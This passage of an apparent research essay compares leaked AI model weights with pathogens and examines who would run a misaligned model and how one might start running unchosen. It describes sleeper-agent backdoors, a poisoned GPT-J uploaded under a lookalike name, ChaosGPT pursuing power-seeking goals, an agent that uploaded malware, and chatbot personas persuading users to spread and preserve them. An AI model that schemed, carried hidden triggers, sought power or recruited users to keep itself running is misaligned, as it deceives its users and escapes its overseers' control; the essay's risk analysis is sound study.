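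The file itself can still spread. If each person who has it shares it with two others, the number of holders grows as the cases did at *R* = 2. But people do that copying, and each new holder still has to decide whether to run the model. After ten rounds, about two thousand people could run it, but perhaps no copies would be running.

The formula does not include how deadly something is. Montague asked readers to compare COVID-19, which killed well under 1% of the people it infected, with rabies, which kills nearly everyone it infects but hardly ever passes between people. COVID-19 has killed far more people. The distinction between harm and spread also matters for deliberately misaligned models. In reply to the forum question *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, one person pointed out that the biological term covers only gains in the ability to cause disease, spread or infect new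 hosts. Giving a bacterium the ability to make insulin doesn't count. Training a model to lie makes it more harmful to whoever runs it, but has no obvious effect on its reproduction number. Training a model to copy itself onto other machines would be much closer to the experiments that worry virologists.

### An outbreak that spread and one that did not

H1N1, a family of influenza viruses, stopped circulating among people in 1957 and came back in 1977. Laboratories isolated it in three places in northern China that May. The Soviet Union was the first to report it to the World Health Organization, and the virus then spread around the world.

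The H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 was almost genetically identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years should have been quite different. It had probably spent most of that time in a freezer, as inactive as model weights that no one is running.

Nobody has settled how the 1977 virus got out. Dhawan and colleagues treat it as an accidental laboratory release. Rozo and Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), thought a vaccine trial more likely. They argued that a single laboratory accident would not easily explain nearly identical viruses in three places at almost the same time. Many samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures, a common sign that scientists have weakened a virus for use in a live vaccine. A leading Chinese virologist had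 also privately told a colleague that the virus came from trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Rozo and Gronvall thought deliberate release as a weapon was unlikely but could not completely rule it out. A more recent review, *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin*, considers a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial the most likely source.

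This dispute matters a great deal to the argument over gain-of-function research. Rozo and Gronvall believed that no laboratory accident had ever caused a global epidemic, and if they were right, critics of the research lose their best historical example. The dispute matters much less to a comparison with weights. If the virus did come from a trial, it needed an operator only once, to deliberately infect the first few thousand people. After that it spread without anyone having to decide anything. In early 1978 it reached the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, where 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total, fell ill in nine days.

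(It was also mild. Rozo and Gronvall give a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal flu.)

In April 1979, someone at a military anthrax plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours, and anthrax spores drifted over a ceramics factory and the surrounding area. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. The true figure is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

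Most of the victims lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. They had breathed in spores from the vent and did not pass the disease to one another, so the reproduction number among people was effectively zero. Once the cloud had settled, the harm was limited to those it had already reached. Montague notes that weapons programmes sometimes preferred agents such as anthrax because a weapon that doesn't spread is easier to control. He adds that the harm such an agent can do is limited by the means of delivering it.

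A leaked model that cannot replicate is closer to the anthrax than to the influenza. It could do serious harm, but how much would depend on its operators. Even so, the anthrax needed less help than weights do. Once the wind had carried it to the people of Sverdlovsk, they only had to breathe to be exposed, but someone has to load a model's weights onto a GPU and send it a prompt.

### A published genome is a closer match

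Leaked weights are information, so it makes sense to compare them with biological information. The best-known example is the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people. Scientists pieced the genome together from preserved remains and published the full sequence in a public database in 2005. Like leaked weights, the sequence could be copied perfectly and could not be taken back, and it could not infect anyone by itself.

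The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy attacked the decision to publish the genome in *A recipe for destruction* (*New York Times*, 2005). They called publication "extremely foolish" and the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction" (quoted by Boing Boing, 2005). They thought it was worse than publishing plans for an atomic bomb, because someone building a bomb would still have to find plutonium or enriched uranium, and a virus needs no such rare material.

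The American government's biosecurity advisory board, the scientists and the journals' editors had already considered the question and supported publication, although late objections from government officials almost stopped it. American Scientist later defended the decision. It said that rebuilding the virus had always looked like "a fairly daunting task", that many people now have some immunity from related strains and vaccines, and that antibiotics can treat the bacterial infections that killed many patients in 1918. It also said that the virus would probably no longer cause a pandemic. But *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) still listed it among the pathogens that could start one.

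The best reason to doubt that a published sequence is enough to make a pathogen comes from *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014), which argued that papers leave out much of what makes an experiment succeed because the researchers could not put it into words. The drug company Amgen tried to reproduce the findings of 53 major cancer papers and failed with 89% of them. In a project to move a genome between bacteria, two researchers worked side by side with the same materials. One had about 2,000 successes and the other had 20, though the less successful researcher thought they were doing the same thing.

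Leaked weights are more worrying than a genome in this respect, because a weights file is already in the form that a computer uses, while somebody still has to make the virus that a genome describes. The counterpart to a biologist's hands-on skill is the inference code, which programmers have written down completely and which works the same way for a beginner as for an expert.

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes how quickly outsiders can put published weights to new uses. One academic group trained an AI model on genomes and, as a precaution, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Within a few weeks of the weights being published, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on the missing kind of data. Pannu and colleagues also warn that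 the biological barriers are falling, as AI models and automated laboratories take over work that used to need experienced people. Genetic sequences may therefore become easier to use, which would narrow the gap between them and model weights.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) traces official concern about synthetic DNA back to a 2002 demonstration that scientists could rebuild a virus without a live sample. Companies that sell DNA can now check what a customer has ordered and refuse to make it. Model weights have no real equivalent to this checkpoint, because someone who rents a GPU is ordering general-purpose computing, and the order doesn't show which model will run on it. The American policy of 2026 likewise applies at the point where a proposal includes making a biological agent, and it leaves most purely computational research alone, even the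 design of new agents. That line works because making the agent is hard and somebody may notice, whereas someone who has a model's weights can get them running in an evening.

Pathogens and models also differ in how they adapt once they are active. Whether a virus rebuilt from its sequence spreads depends on its chemistry and the people around it, and it can adapt only through random copying errors. Influenza makes roughly one error per 100,000 letters, so about one new genome in eight carries a fresh mistake, and the occasional useful one survives. Copies of a weights file don't change this way, but a running model with a harness can read an error message, work out what went wrong and try something else within seconds. It can also write to a person and ask for help.

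### Which version of the contrast survives

Pathogens and models both need a host, but people catch and pass on influenza without choosing to, whereas a leaked weights file normally stays inactive until somebody chooses to run it. That difference holds at the first step, and it holds at every later step only if running copies cannot start others. A model that could reliably start new copies would be more like the 1977 influenza, which on the vaccine-trial account began with a human decision and then spread from person to person, than like the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, which did not spread between people.

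Even in this form, the contrast is mainly a reason to worry less about accidents. If Gryphon Scientific's even split between accidents and misuse also held for leaked models, which is only a guess, a barrier that stopped every accident would halve the risk. The risk from misuse would remain, and misusing a weights file takes far less skill than misusing a published genome.

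## Who would choose to run a misaligned model

Running leaked weights takes little money or skill, so the danger depends heavily on who would want to run them. Someone with a harmful plan usually wants a model that follows instructions, and free models that do so are easy to find. It isn't obvious why they would choose a misaligned model that might deceive them or act against them.

### Why a scheming model makes a bad accomplice

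*Misalignment or misuse?* makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that outdoes people at virtually all intellectual work. An AI is aligned, in the paper's sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Operators cannot control an AI that isn't at least somewhat aligned, so they cannot use it to carry out a plan. Someone who wanted to set up a dictatorship could not rely on an AI that kept pursuing a goal of its own. Training a model to be helpful and honest therefore also makes it easier to misuse. The paper suggests that the same trade-off may exist for current systems, with lower stakes.

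The problem gets worse as a plan gets longer. If a model does each step as asked with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that it does all *k* steps of a plan as asked is *r<sup>k</sup>*. A 20-step plan therefore succeeds about 36% of the time if the model is 95% reliable on each step, and about 82% of the time if it is 99% reliable. A scheming model would be worse, because its failures would not be independent. It might do nineteen steps perfectly and cheat on the twentieth, by which time the operator would trust it.

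Many misaligned models behave well most of the time, so a criminal might lose little by running one. A sleeper agent, for example, would be an ordinary, useful model to a criminal who never happened to use its trigger. But a free model with no hidden trigger would serve just as well. Someone who knows the trigger and can get an enemy to use the model would have a reason to prefer the sleeper agent.

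A model can be misaligned in a way that suits its user. Researchers call a model misaligned because it does what its developers, or people in general, would not want, but someone who wants to spread insults or bad medical advice may want such a model. *Misalignment or misuse?* separates static alignment, where an AI's goals happen to match a person's now, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as the person's goals change. A hateful model and a hateful user are statically aligned, which is enough for flooding a website with abuse but not for a long plan that has to change along the way. The paper also warns that with a very powerful AI, partial alignment might allow a single act of misuse, which could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

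The operator could also fine-tune the model to make it obedient. That would be worthwhile only if the model were more capable than the ones anybody can download, and the fine-tuned model would no longer be the misaligned one people feared.

There are few reasons to run a misaligned model as it is, and most have little to do with ordinary crime. They include curiosity and wanting an audience. A few people might even want an AI that nobody controls.

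### Means are easier to list than motives

Zhang proposes a taxonomy of people who might misuse a model. It rates them on six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. None of the attributes covers what the person wants, because Zhang chose them by asking which capacities would help someone do harm with AI. A gang that wanted an obedient model and a cult that wanted an uncontrollable one could have identical profiles.

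AI companies' safety policies have a similar gap. Zhang compared twelve and found that they mostly described attackers by skill and resources, such as "moderately skilled actor", or only by a category, such as "terrorists". Several did not describe an attacker.

The taxonomy is still useful for judging what people are able to do. Someone in the second of its five tiers of technical sophistication can run a model on their own hardware, but editing the weights to change the model's behaviour takes someone in the fourth. Few people need that much skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. The framework leaves out the risk of people losing control of a model, because it found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. It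 therefore says little about someone who would run a model *because* it is misaligned.

### Researchers and hobbyists

The people most likely to run a misaligned model want to see what it does, so an obedient model would be no use to them. Safety researchers already run misaligned models, and an outside researcher might want a leaked one.

Hobbyists act quickly when a model leaks, as they did with LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta let researchers apply for access but did not publish the weights. On March 3, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Torrents let people who are downloading a file pass pieces of it to one another.

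The next day, a user announced that he had loaded the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, into about 22 GB of graphics memory. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quotes him as saying he was "running some fun prompts to test it out". High-end gaming cards of the time had 24 GB, so a home computer with such a card could run this version.

In an interview with The Verge on March 6, shawwn (2023), a programmer who helped spread the files, described how this happened. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, shawwn noticed Meta's original download link, which the leaker had apparently included by mistake. The link still worked, and files downloaded from it at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed, the largest version, with 65 billion parameters at two bytes each, would take about ten minutes. Within about half an hour, shawwn was experimenting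 with the model, and told everyone about the link.

Meta shut the link off less than two hours after that. Shawwn started work at around two in the morning and had a complete copy online 90 minutes later, using a storage service that didn't charge for downloads. The announcement got more than 140,000 views. Shawwn had no count of downloads but assumed that thousands of people had the model.

The account also shows how operators can improve a leaked model. Early users thought LLaMA was bad, but shawwn blamed the settings in the code that came with it, saying the temperature was too high and nothing discouraged the model from repeating itself. After changing these settings, shawwn thought the model came close to the best version of GPT-3, then a leading commercial model. According to the interview, running the largest version cost about $2 an hour on a single A100, which would have required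 compressing it to roughly one byte per parameter.

In June 2023 two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), a statement from Senator Hawley's office. The programmer, shawwn, had been less worried. He told The Verge that using a language model for evil takes "talent, dedication, and time", which people with bad intentions tend to lack. But the same interview included a hypothetical model that telephoned elderly people all day to trick them out of their bank details.

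There is no well-known case of serious harm that investigators traced to the leaked copies of LLaMA. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody was monitoring those copies and Meta published later versions itself, so it would be hard to tell whether a given fraud used the leaked files. LLaMA was also weak by 2026 standards.

Later leaks have happened in a similar way. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a model circulating online was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. He said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

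LLaMA, which was not deliberately misaligned, attracted people because it was good and hard to get. A leaked model with a reputation for scheming would attract a somewhat different crowd, but curiosity would draw them in much the same way. Most of them would mean no harm, but they might be careless, for instance by giving the model a command line on a machine that holds their passwords.

### Provocateurs

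Some people run a badly behaved model because it will get attention, and there are two well-documented cases.

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned an open model on several years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for racism and other abuse. He named it GPT-4chan and called it "the most horrible model on the internet". According to The Gradient (2022), he connected it to bots that posted on the same board as if they were people. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. Users were confused at first, then worked out from the number of posts that a bot was responsible. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and returned them to the board, according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022).

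On June 3, 2022, he published a video about it, along with the weights and the code to run them on a server. He kept back the harness, the code for the bots. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and soon removed it. Fortune (2022) reported that Clem Delangue, the site's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Before Hugging Face removed the model, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere.

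Kilcher told The Verge that the GPT-4chan project was a prank, and that bots and foul language were normal on that board. He asked his critics for one concrete example of harm that the model had caused and that an existing model could not have caused. One critic compared this request to a polluter asking which particular case of lung cancer the pollution had caused. The Gradient's article sided with the critics, arguing that someone who could program but knew little about AI now had most of what they needed for a hate-speech bot, even without Kilcher's bot code. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning what he had done.

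The critics were right that this kind of harm is hard to trace, so nobody knows how much there was. The case gives firmer evidence about why someone would run such a model. Kilcher wanted the model's bad behaviour because it made the video worth watching, and some of the people who downloaded the model presumably wanted it for its bad behaviour too.

In 2023 somebody went further and told an AI to destroy humanity. The AI, ChaosGPT, was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free harness that lets a model set its own next steps. Its operator told it to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", gave it goals that included world domination and immortality, and let it continue without waiting for approval. It could browse the web, save files and run code. The underlying model was ordinary GPT-3.5, which the operator reached through OpenAI's paid service, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT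 is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the USSR tested in 1961. It then reasoned that it would need more power to get such a weapon, and that the way to gain power was to manipulate people within the law. So it posted on Twitter about how destructive and selfish humans were. Futurism found that it had made no real progress towards ending the world.

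The operator may have meant this to be funny, but they still put a model in a harness, gave it the worst goals they could think of and let it run without supervision, for an audience on YouTube. The model was weak, and OpenAI could have cut off access to it at any time, which a developer can't do with a leaked model. That audience might have found a model trained by researchers to seek power more entertaining.

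### Criminals

Criminals can already get open-weight models that no longer refuse dangerous requests, which suit them better than a misaligned model would. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 such models made with one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, put the number at more than 6,500 in July 2026, counting three labels that uploaders use for such models.

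Some models that lack refusals aren't labelled that way. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use these models, found one that had probably never learned to refuse, because its makers had removed examples of refusals from its training datasets. The researchers mapped the links between models and training datasets to infer which other unlabelled models were likely to lack refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face and found a growing number of altered models.

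These figures don't show how many people use the models for crime, and some of the models are probably near-copies. Many people dislike refusals for innocent reasons. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model that refuses nothing may not have been designed for either. In early October the site took down a model whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. Others with similar advertising stayed up, and the company did not answer questions about the difference.

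Some of these models are capable as well as obedient. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model and found that it wrote working attacks on known web browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. The uploader of another altered model said that it still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. A criminal can see a refusal and rephrase the request or try another model, but a scheming model might appear to comply while sending the stolen money somewhere else.

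Criminals would also have little time to check whether a stolen research model was deceptive. One of Zhang's worked examples is a gang of five with rented infrastructure, between $50,000 and $1 million to spend, and a time horizon of a week at most. Because they want money quickly, it would make no sense for them to spend that week testing the model when an hour would be enough to download one that follows their instructions.

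Some criminals might still choose to run a misaligned model. If researchers had trained a model to manipulate people and it leaked, a fraudster might find it useful without changing it. A gang might also steal a misaligned model for its abilities and retrain it. Both cases are conjecture, whereas criminals' use of obedient models is documented.

### States

A government with a strong intelligence service could steal a model's weights rather than wait for a leak. Zhang describes a five-tier scale that the research organisation RAND uses to classify attackers. The top two tiers are operations by the most capable cyber institutions, and the bottom tiers are amateurs and lone professionals with up to $10,000. *Misalignment or misuse?* notes that even the NSA and the CIA have had severe security breaches, and that the high cost of training leading models makes their weights worth stealing.

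The same paper cites reports that state actors have tried to misuse AI models, so the general motive is documented. It is less clear why a state would want a deliberately misaligned model. It might want to learn what a foreign laboratory knows about deception and how to detect it. The state could run the model on a machine with no outside connection, and would probably run it more carefully than any hobbyist.

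Sabotage is the more worrying motive. A state that knew a sleeper agent's trigger could pass the model to a rival under another name, and the rival's staff would run it without knowing what it was. The state would want the model because it acts against its users. There is no public case of a state doing this with a leaked research model, though a successful operation would probably be secret.

### People who want mass destruction

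Losing control of the model would be a disaster for most people with a harmful plan, but a few might not mind. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The philosopher Émile Torres has written about "omnicidal agents", who would kill everyone if they could. Torres's examples include apocalyptic religious groups and people who think the planet would be better off without humans.

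Such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and attacked people with it in 1995. Zhang estimates that the cult's sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 prices. But groups with that much money are rare. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000.

Running a leaked model would not take much money. Zhang's example of a lone attacker is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology with less than $1,000 and several months to spare. Renting an A100 for three to six weeks would cost $1,000 at $1 to $2 an hour.

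But this student wouldn't necessarily want a misaligned model. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has a long plan in which mistakes can cause serious setbacks, and needs reliable help even more than a fraudster does. A misaligned model would appeal only to someone who planned to let it loose and leave the destruction to the AI. That would work only if the model were both capable of mass destruction and inclined to cause it, so a model trained to give bad financial advice would be no use.

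The model's particular goal might not matter much, because power is useful for almost any goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats as credible but unproven the claim that a very capable misaligned AI would disempower humanity for this reason. It says that AIs with limited goals, or ones that rely more on habits than plans, may seek power less. If the argument is right, models become more attractive to omnicidal people as they become more capable. ChaosGPT shows that the models available in 2023 were too weak to be much use to such a person. The models of 2026 are far stronger, but there is still no documented case of anyone running a misaligned model to cause mass death.

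### People who think the model deserves freedom

Someone might run a leaked model for the model's own sake. If they believed it was conscious, they might think it wrong to keep it on a laboratory's disk or to retrain it until it obeyed. They might even see its disobedience as proof that it had a will of its own, in which case they would not accept an obedient model instead.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. He published conversations with it but did not leak its weights. There is no known case of anyone running a stolen model to free it.

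People who consider the model a person could be unusually dangerous operators despite their good intentions. A hobbyist who saw a model misbehave would probably stop it, and so would a criminal whom it had cheated. But these people might refuse to switch it off, keep paying for its servers, and give it money or accounts to use without restriction. Some might also work at the laboratory that built it and could leak the weights themselves.

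### How the groups compare

| Who | Reason to prefer a misaligned model | Means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and hobbyists | They want to see the misbehaviour | A home or rented GPU and free software | Documented: researchers run such models, and a hobbyist ran LLaMA the day after it leaked |
| Provocateurs | Bad behaviour draws an audience | The same, plus a harness | Documented with other models: GPT-4chan and ChaosGPT |
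| Criminals | Usually none, unless the misbehaviour suits the crime | From a lone fraudster to gangs with millions of dollars | Documented for obedient models, conjecture for misaligned ones |
| States | Study, or sabotage of a rival | Enough to steal weights and run the largest models | Attempts to misuse AI are documented, but these motives are conjecture |
| People who want mass destruction | They don't mind losing control | Usually little money, but enough for a rented GPU | Such people exist, but their running a misaligned model is conjecture |
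| People who want to free the model | Disobedience looks like a will of its own | Unknown, possibly an insider's access | The belief is documented, but acting on it this way is conjecture |

The chance that someone who holds the weights would run the model harmfully therefore varies a great deal between groups. It may be close to zero for most criminals, which supports the case for the operator barrier, and much higher for a handful of people who may never get a copy. But weights can pass from one group to another. Someone whom Meta had approved apparently leaked LLaMA, a programmer who only wanted to try it made it easy to download, and after that anyone could get it. A misaligned model could reach a dangerous operator in the same way, through people who meant no harm and were curious to see what it would do.

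## Whether a misaligned model could start running without anyone choosing it

A hobbyist who runs a leaked scheming model out of curiosity at least knows what it is. The need for an operator is a weaker barrier if people can run such a model by mistake, or if a program can start one while nobody is watching. Somebody would still own the machine, but nobody would have decided to run that particular model, and the comparison with pathogens is reassuring only if someone has to make that decision.

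### The wrong model under a trusted name

A misaligned fine-tune of Qwen3.6-27B would have the same size and layout as the original and run on the same software. Most people who download a model can tell which one they are getting only from the name on the page.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security tried this. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they edited a single fact in GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the publisher name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The model answered other questions as before. On ToxiGen, a test about hateful language, its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%.

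That small difference is less surprising than it sounds, because ToxiGen is unrelated to the moon landing. But a tester who doesn't know what to look for has the same difficulty finding any hidden trait, including a sleeper agent's response to its trigger.

Nobody showed that the fake fooled many people. The page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced the fake. Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact" in a report included in the same database.

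Criminals have since given better evidence that fake models can attract users. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation of an OpenAI model among the most popular pages on Hugging Face. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), put the downloads at over 200,000 in a day, though the company thought somebody had probably inflated the figure. Later that year fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 appeared on the site. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (roughly, "They wanted to run Qwen2 and ran a crypto farm"), reports that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. These attackers wanted to install ordinary malware, but the false names would have worked just as well to get people to run misaligned weights.

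Unaware operators change the earlier estimate of how many people must have a model before one of them runs it. Someone who knows they have a schemer may have a one in a thousand chance of running it harmfully, but people who think they have an ordinary model downloaded it to use it. If 2,000 people download a schemer passed off as an ordinary model and 60% of them start it, 1,200 copies are running, and none of those people had to be reckless or malicious.

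Most people who unknowingly ran a misaligned model would stop as soon as it behaved strangely, so models whose misbehaviour is rare or hard to see are more likely to keep running. A sleeper agent, which misbehaves only when triggered, could run on someone's server for months, while a model that gives appalling medical advice in half its answers might be shut down within hours.

A saboteur could give the model a false name deliberately. Someone would then still have made a knowing choice, but not the person who runs the model. Carelessness could also lead someone to run the model unknowingly. A leaked file might pass between several people until one of them posts it with a vague name and no description, or a researcher might load the wrong version from a shared folder without any leak. There is no known case of a deliberately misaligned research model reaching ordinary users through sabotage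 or carelessness of this kind.

### Programs that fetch a model by name

Much of the software that uses open models downloads them automatically. A developer writes the publisher's name and the model's name into a program once, and the program fetches the files whenever it needs them.

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found a weakness in this arrangement. After a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name. A program that still used that name would then fetch whatever the new owner had uploaded.

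Some of these programs would have given no sign of trouble beforehand. If a publisher had moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address until somebody else registered the old name. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate this with an invented dental company that is bought by a rival. Clinics keep using its model for spotting tooth decay and eventually receive a stranger's model instead.

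Saraf and Balassiano then tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers pick a model from a catalogue and start it on rented machines. Both catalogues listed models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned publisher names and uploaded a model containing test code. When the service started the model, the code gave them access to the machine running it, although at Google this was an isolated environment with limited reach. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names somebody could take over.

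Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now checks its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have gone. Developers can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of a model or keeping their own copy. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano thought the wider risk remained, because many systems treated a name as proof of identity.

The test delivered code, not a misaligned model, but someone could substitute weights the same way. The service would then provide the GPU and inference code, and its customers would provide the prompts. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a model could start running without a person choosing it.

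Memory would limit which models an attacker could substitute. A model with one billion parameters takes up 2 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a company might run it on a card with 16 GB. If someone replaced it with a misaligned 27-billion-parameter model, the 54 GB of weights would not fit and the program would stop with an error. A misaligned model about the same size as the original would load without trouble.

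### Services that process new uploads

People also run scripts that compress, merge, test or host newly released models, often without looking closely at each one. These scripts could pick up a leaked model from a public site. The risk depends on what the script does with the weights.

Compressing a model is mostly arithmetic on the stored numbers. Some methods also pass sample text through the network to find which numbers need the most precision, so the model runs for a while, but nothing acts on its output.

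Merging combines two models of the same design. In the simplest version, each new weight is an average of the two old ones:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *λw*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*w*<sub>B</sub>

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of model A. The computer only does arithmetic on stored numbers here, so neither model runs. But if model A was misaligned, the merged model might keep some of the misalignment and would probably have a new name. Whether a particular trait survived would depend on the trait and on *λ*.

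An automatic test does run the model. Usually a program gives it fixed questions and marks the answers, so a misaligned model can do little except answer badly. Coding tests are riskier because the testing program executes the code the model writes, so a careful tester runs them on an isolated machine. Huynh and Hardouin worried that a government or a rich organisation could make a poisoned model good enough to top Hugging Face's public ranking, and that people would then choose it for its score.

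Hosting is the most serious case because a hosting service keeps the model ready for customers, some of whom may connect it to a harness.

There is no well-known example of such a service accidentally running a deliberately misaligned model. It could happen, because these scripts exist so that people don't have to review every upload. But a model normally has little opportunity to act while it is being compressed, merged or tested.

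### AI agents that download models

An agent that can install software can also install another model. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to build a tool that summarises confidential documents without sending them to an outside service. The agent might search Hugging Face for a small model, download it and start a server. If the agent picked a fake, the employee who set the task might never learn which model was reading the documents.

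In some of their replication tests, Air and colleagues saw agents download weights from Hugging Face although nobody had suggested it, so part of this scenario has already happened. Those agents were looking for a particular, well-known model, so the tests don't show how carefully an agent would choose among strangers' uploads.

A stranger case came to light in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the security company JFrog traced a fake Llama model to an AI agent running on GPT-5.4. The upload contained a password-stealing program but no weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded another fake, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site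 disabled all 13 of the account's pages that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

This case involved no actual model, so no misaligned model started running. But an agent published a supposed model and triggered its contents in less time than a person would need to read the page.

Agents might screen models poorly for other reasons too. An agent that ranks models by popularity could be misled by inflated download counts like those HiddenLayer suspected. An agent may also need a model that can take actions, and would then connect it to tools immediately, whereas a person trying out a model usually starts with a chat window. Both are guesses about how agents would behave.

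Even here, a person or company has already paid for the hardware and given the agent permission to install things. They are still the operator, but they no longer choose which model runs.

### Chat models that recruit their users

Someone attached to a chatbot might keep it running when they would otherwise have stopped, or help it spread. The best-known description of this is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners had become absorbed in conversations with a chatbot, and recorded 115 specific cases. Lopez roughly guessed that there were between 2,000 and some tens of thousands of cases in total.

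Most cases began with GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, and became common around the start of April 2025. Typically, the model took on a persona that described itself as conscious or newly awake. The user began to post its writings, often about spirals and recursion, and sometimes let it write nearly all of their comments. Many users also set up forums or campaigned for AI rights.

They shared two kinds of text. A "seed", as Lopez calls it, is a prompt that brings out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on the newer ChatGPT 5. A "spore" is a longer collection of text that defines one persona, so that the user can restore it later or move it to another company's model. The chatbot had often suggested the move.

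OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. Users protested, some grieving as if they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought it back within days.

Lopez compared the harmful cases to parasitism, but allowed that a parasite need not intend anything. Several readers objected. One thought many of the users believed they were helping a fellow being in need, which would make them misguided altruists rather than victims. Another thought the model was only amplifying the users' own ideas. A third pointed out that nothing in ChatGPT's training obviously rewards a model for spreading itself, so any appearance of a plan needs some other explanation. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, asked what the comparison with parasites would predict. Lopez's cases come from people who posted publicly, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens among all users.

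Seeds and spores are prompts. They can bring out a persona in a model that is already running, but they contain none of the leaked model's weights. If researchers had trained a model to sabotage code whenever a trigger appeared, a user could copy the model's common phrases into another chatbot without copying the sabotage.

Recruitment could help the leaked model itself in a more ordinary way, if it persuaded a user to refuse to switch it off or to send the files to friends. The campaign for GPT-4o is good evidence that some people will go to a lot of trouble to keep a model available. Someone who had the weights wouldn't need to persuade a company and would only have to keep paying to run the model. But a model has to be running before it can persuade anyone, so recruitment can prolong a run or lead to later ones but can't explain the first run.

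### When the danger is code in the file

Nearly all reports of "malicious models" are about ordinary code, though they can give the impression that weights sometimes start themselves. An older way of saving models, Python's pickle format, lets a file include instructions that the computer runs while loading it. Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent this. A safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading it runs no code from the file. A download may still include separate program files, which some loading software will run if the user permits it.

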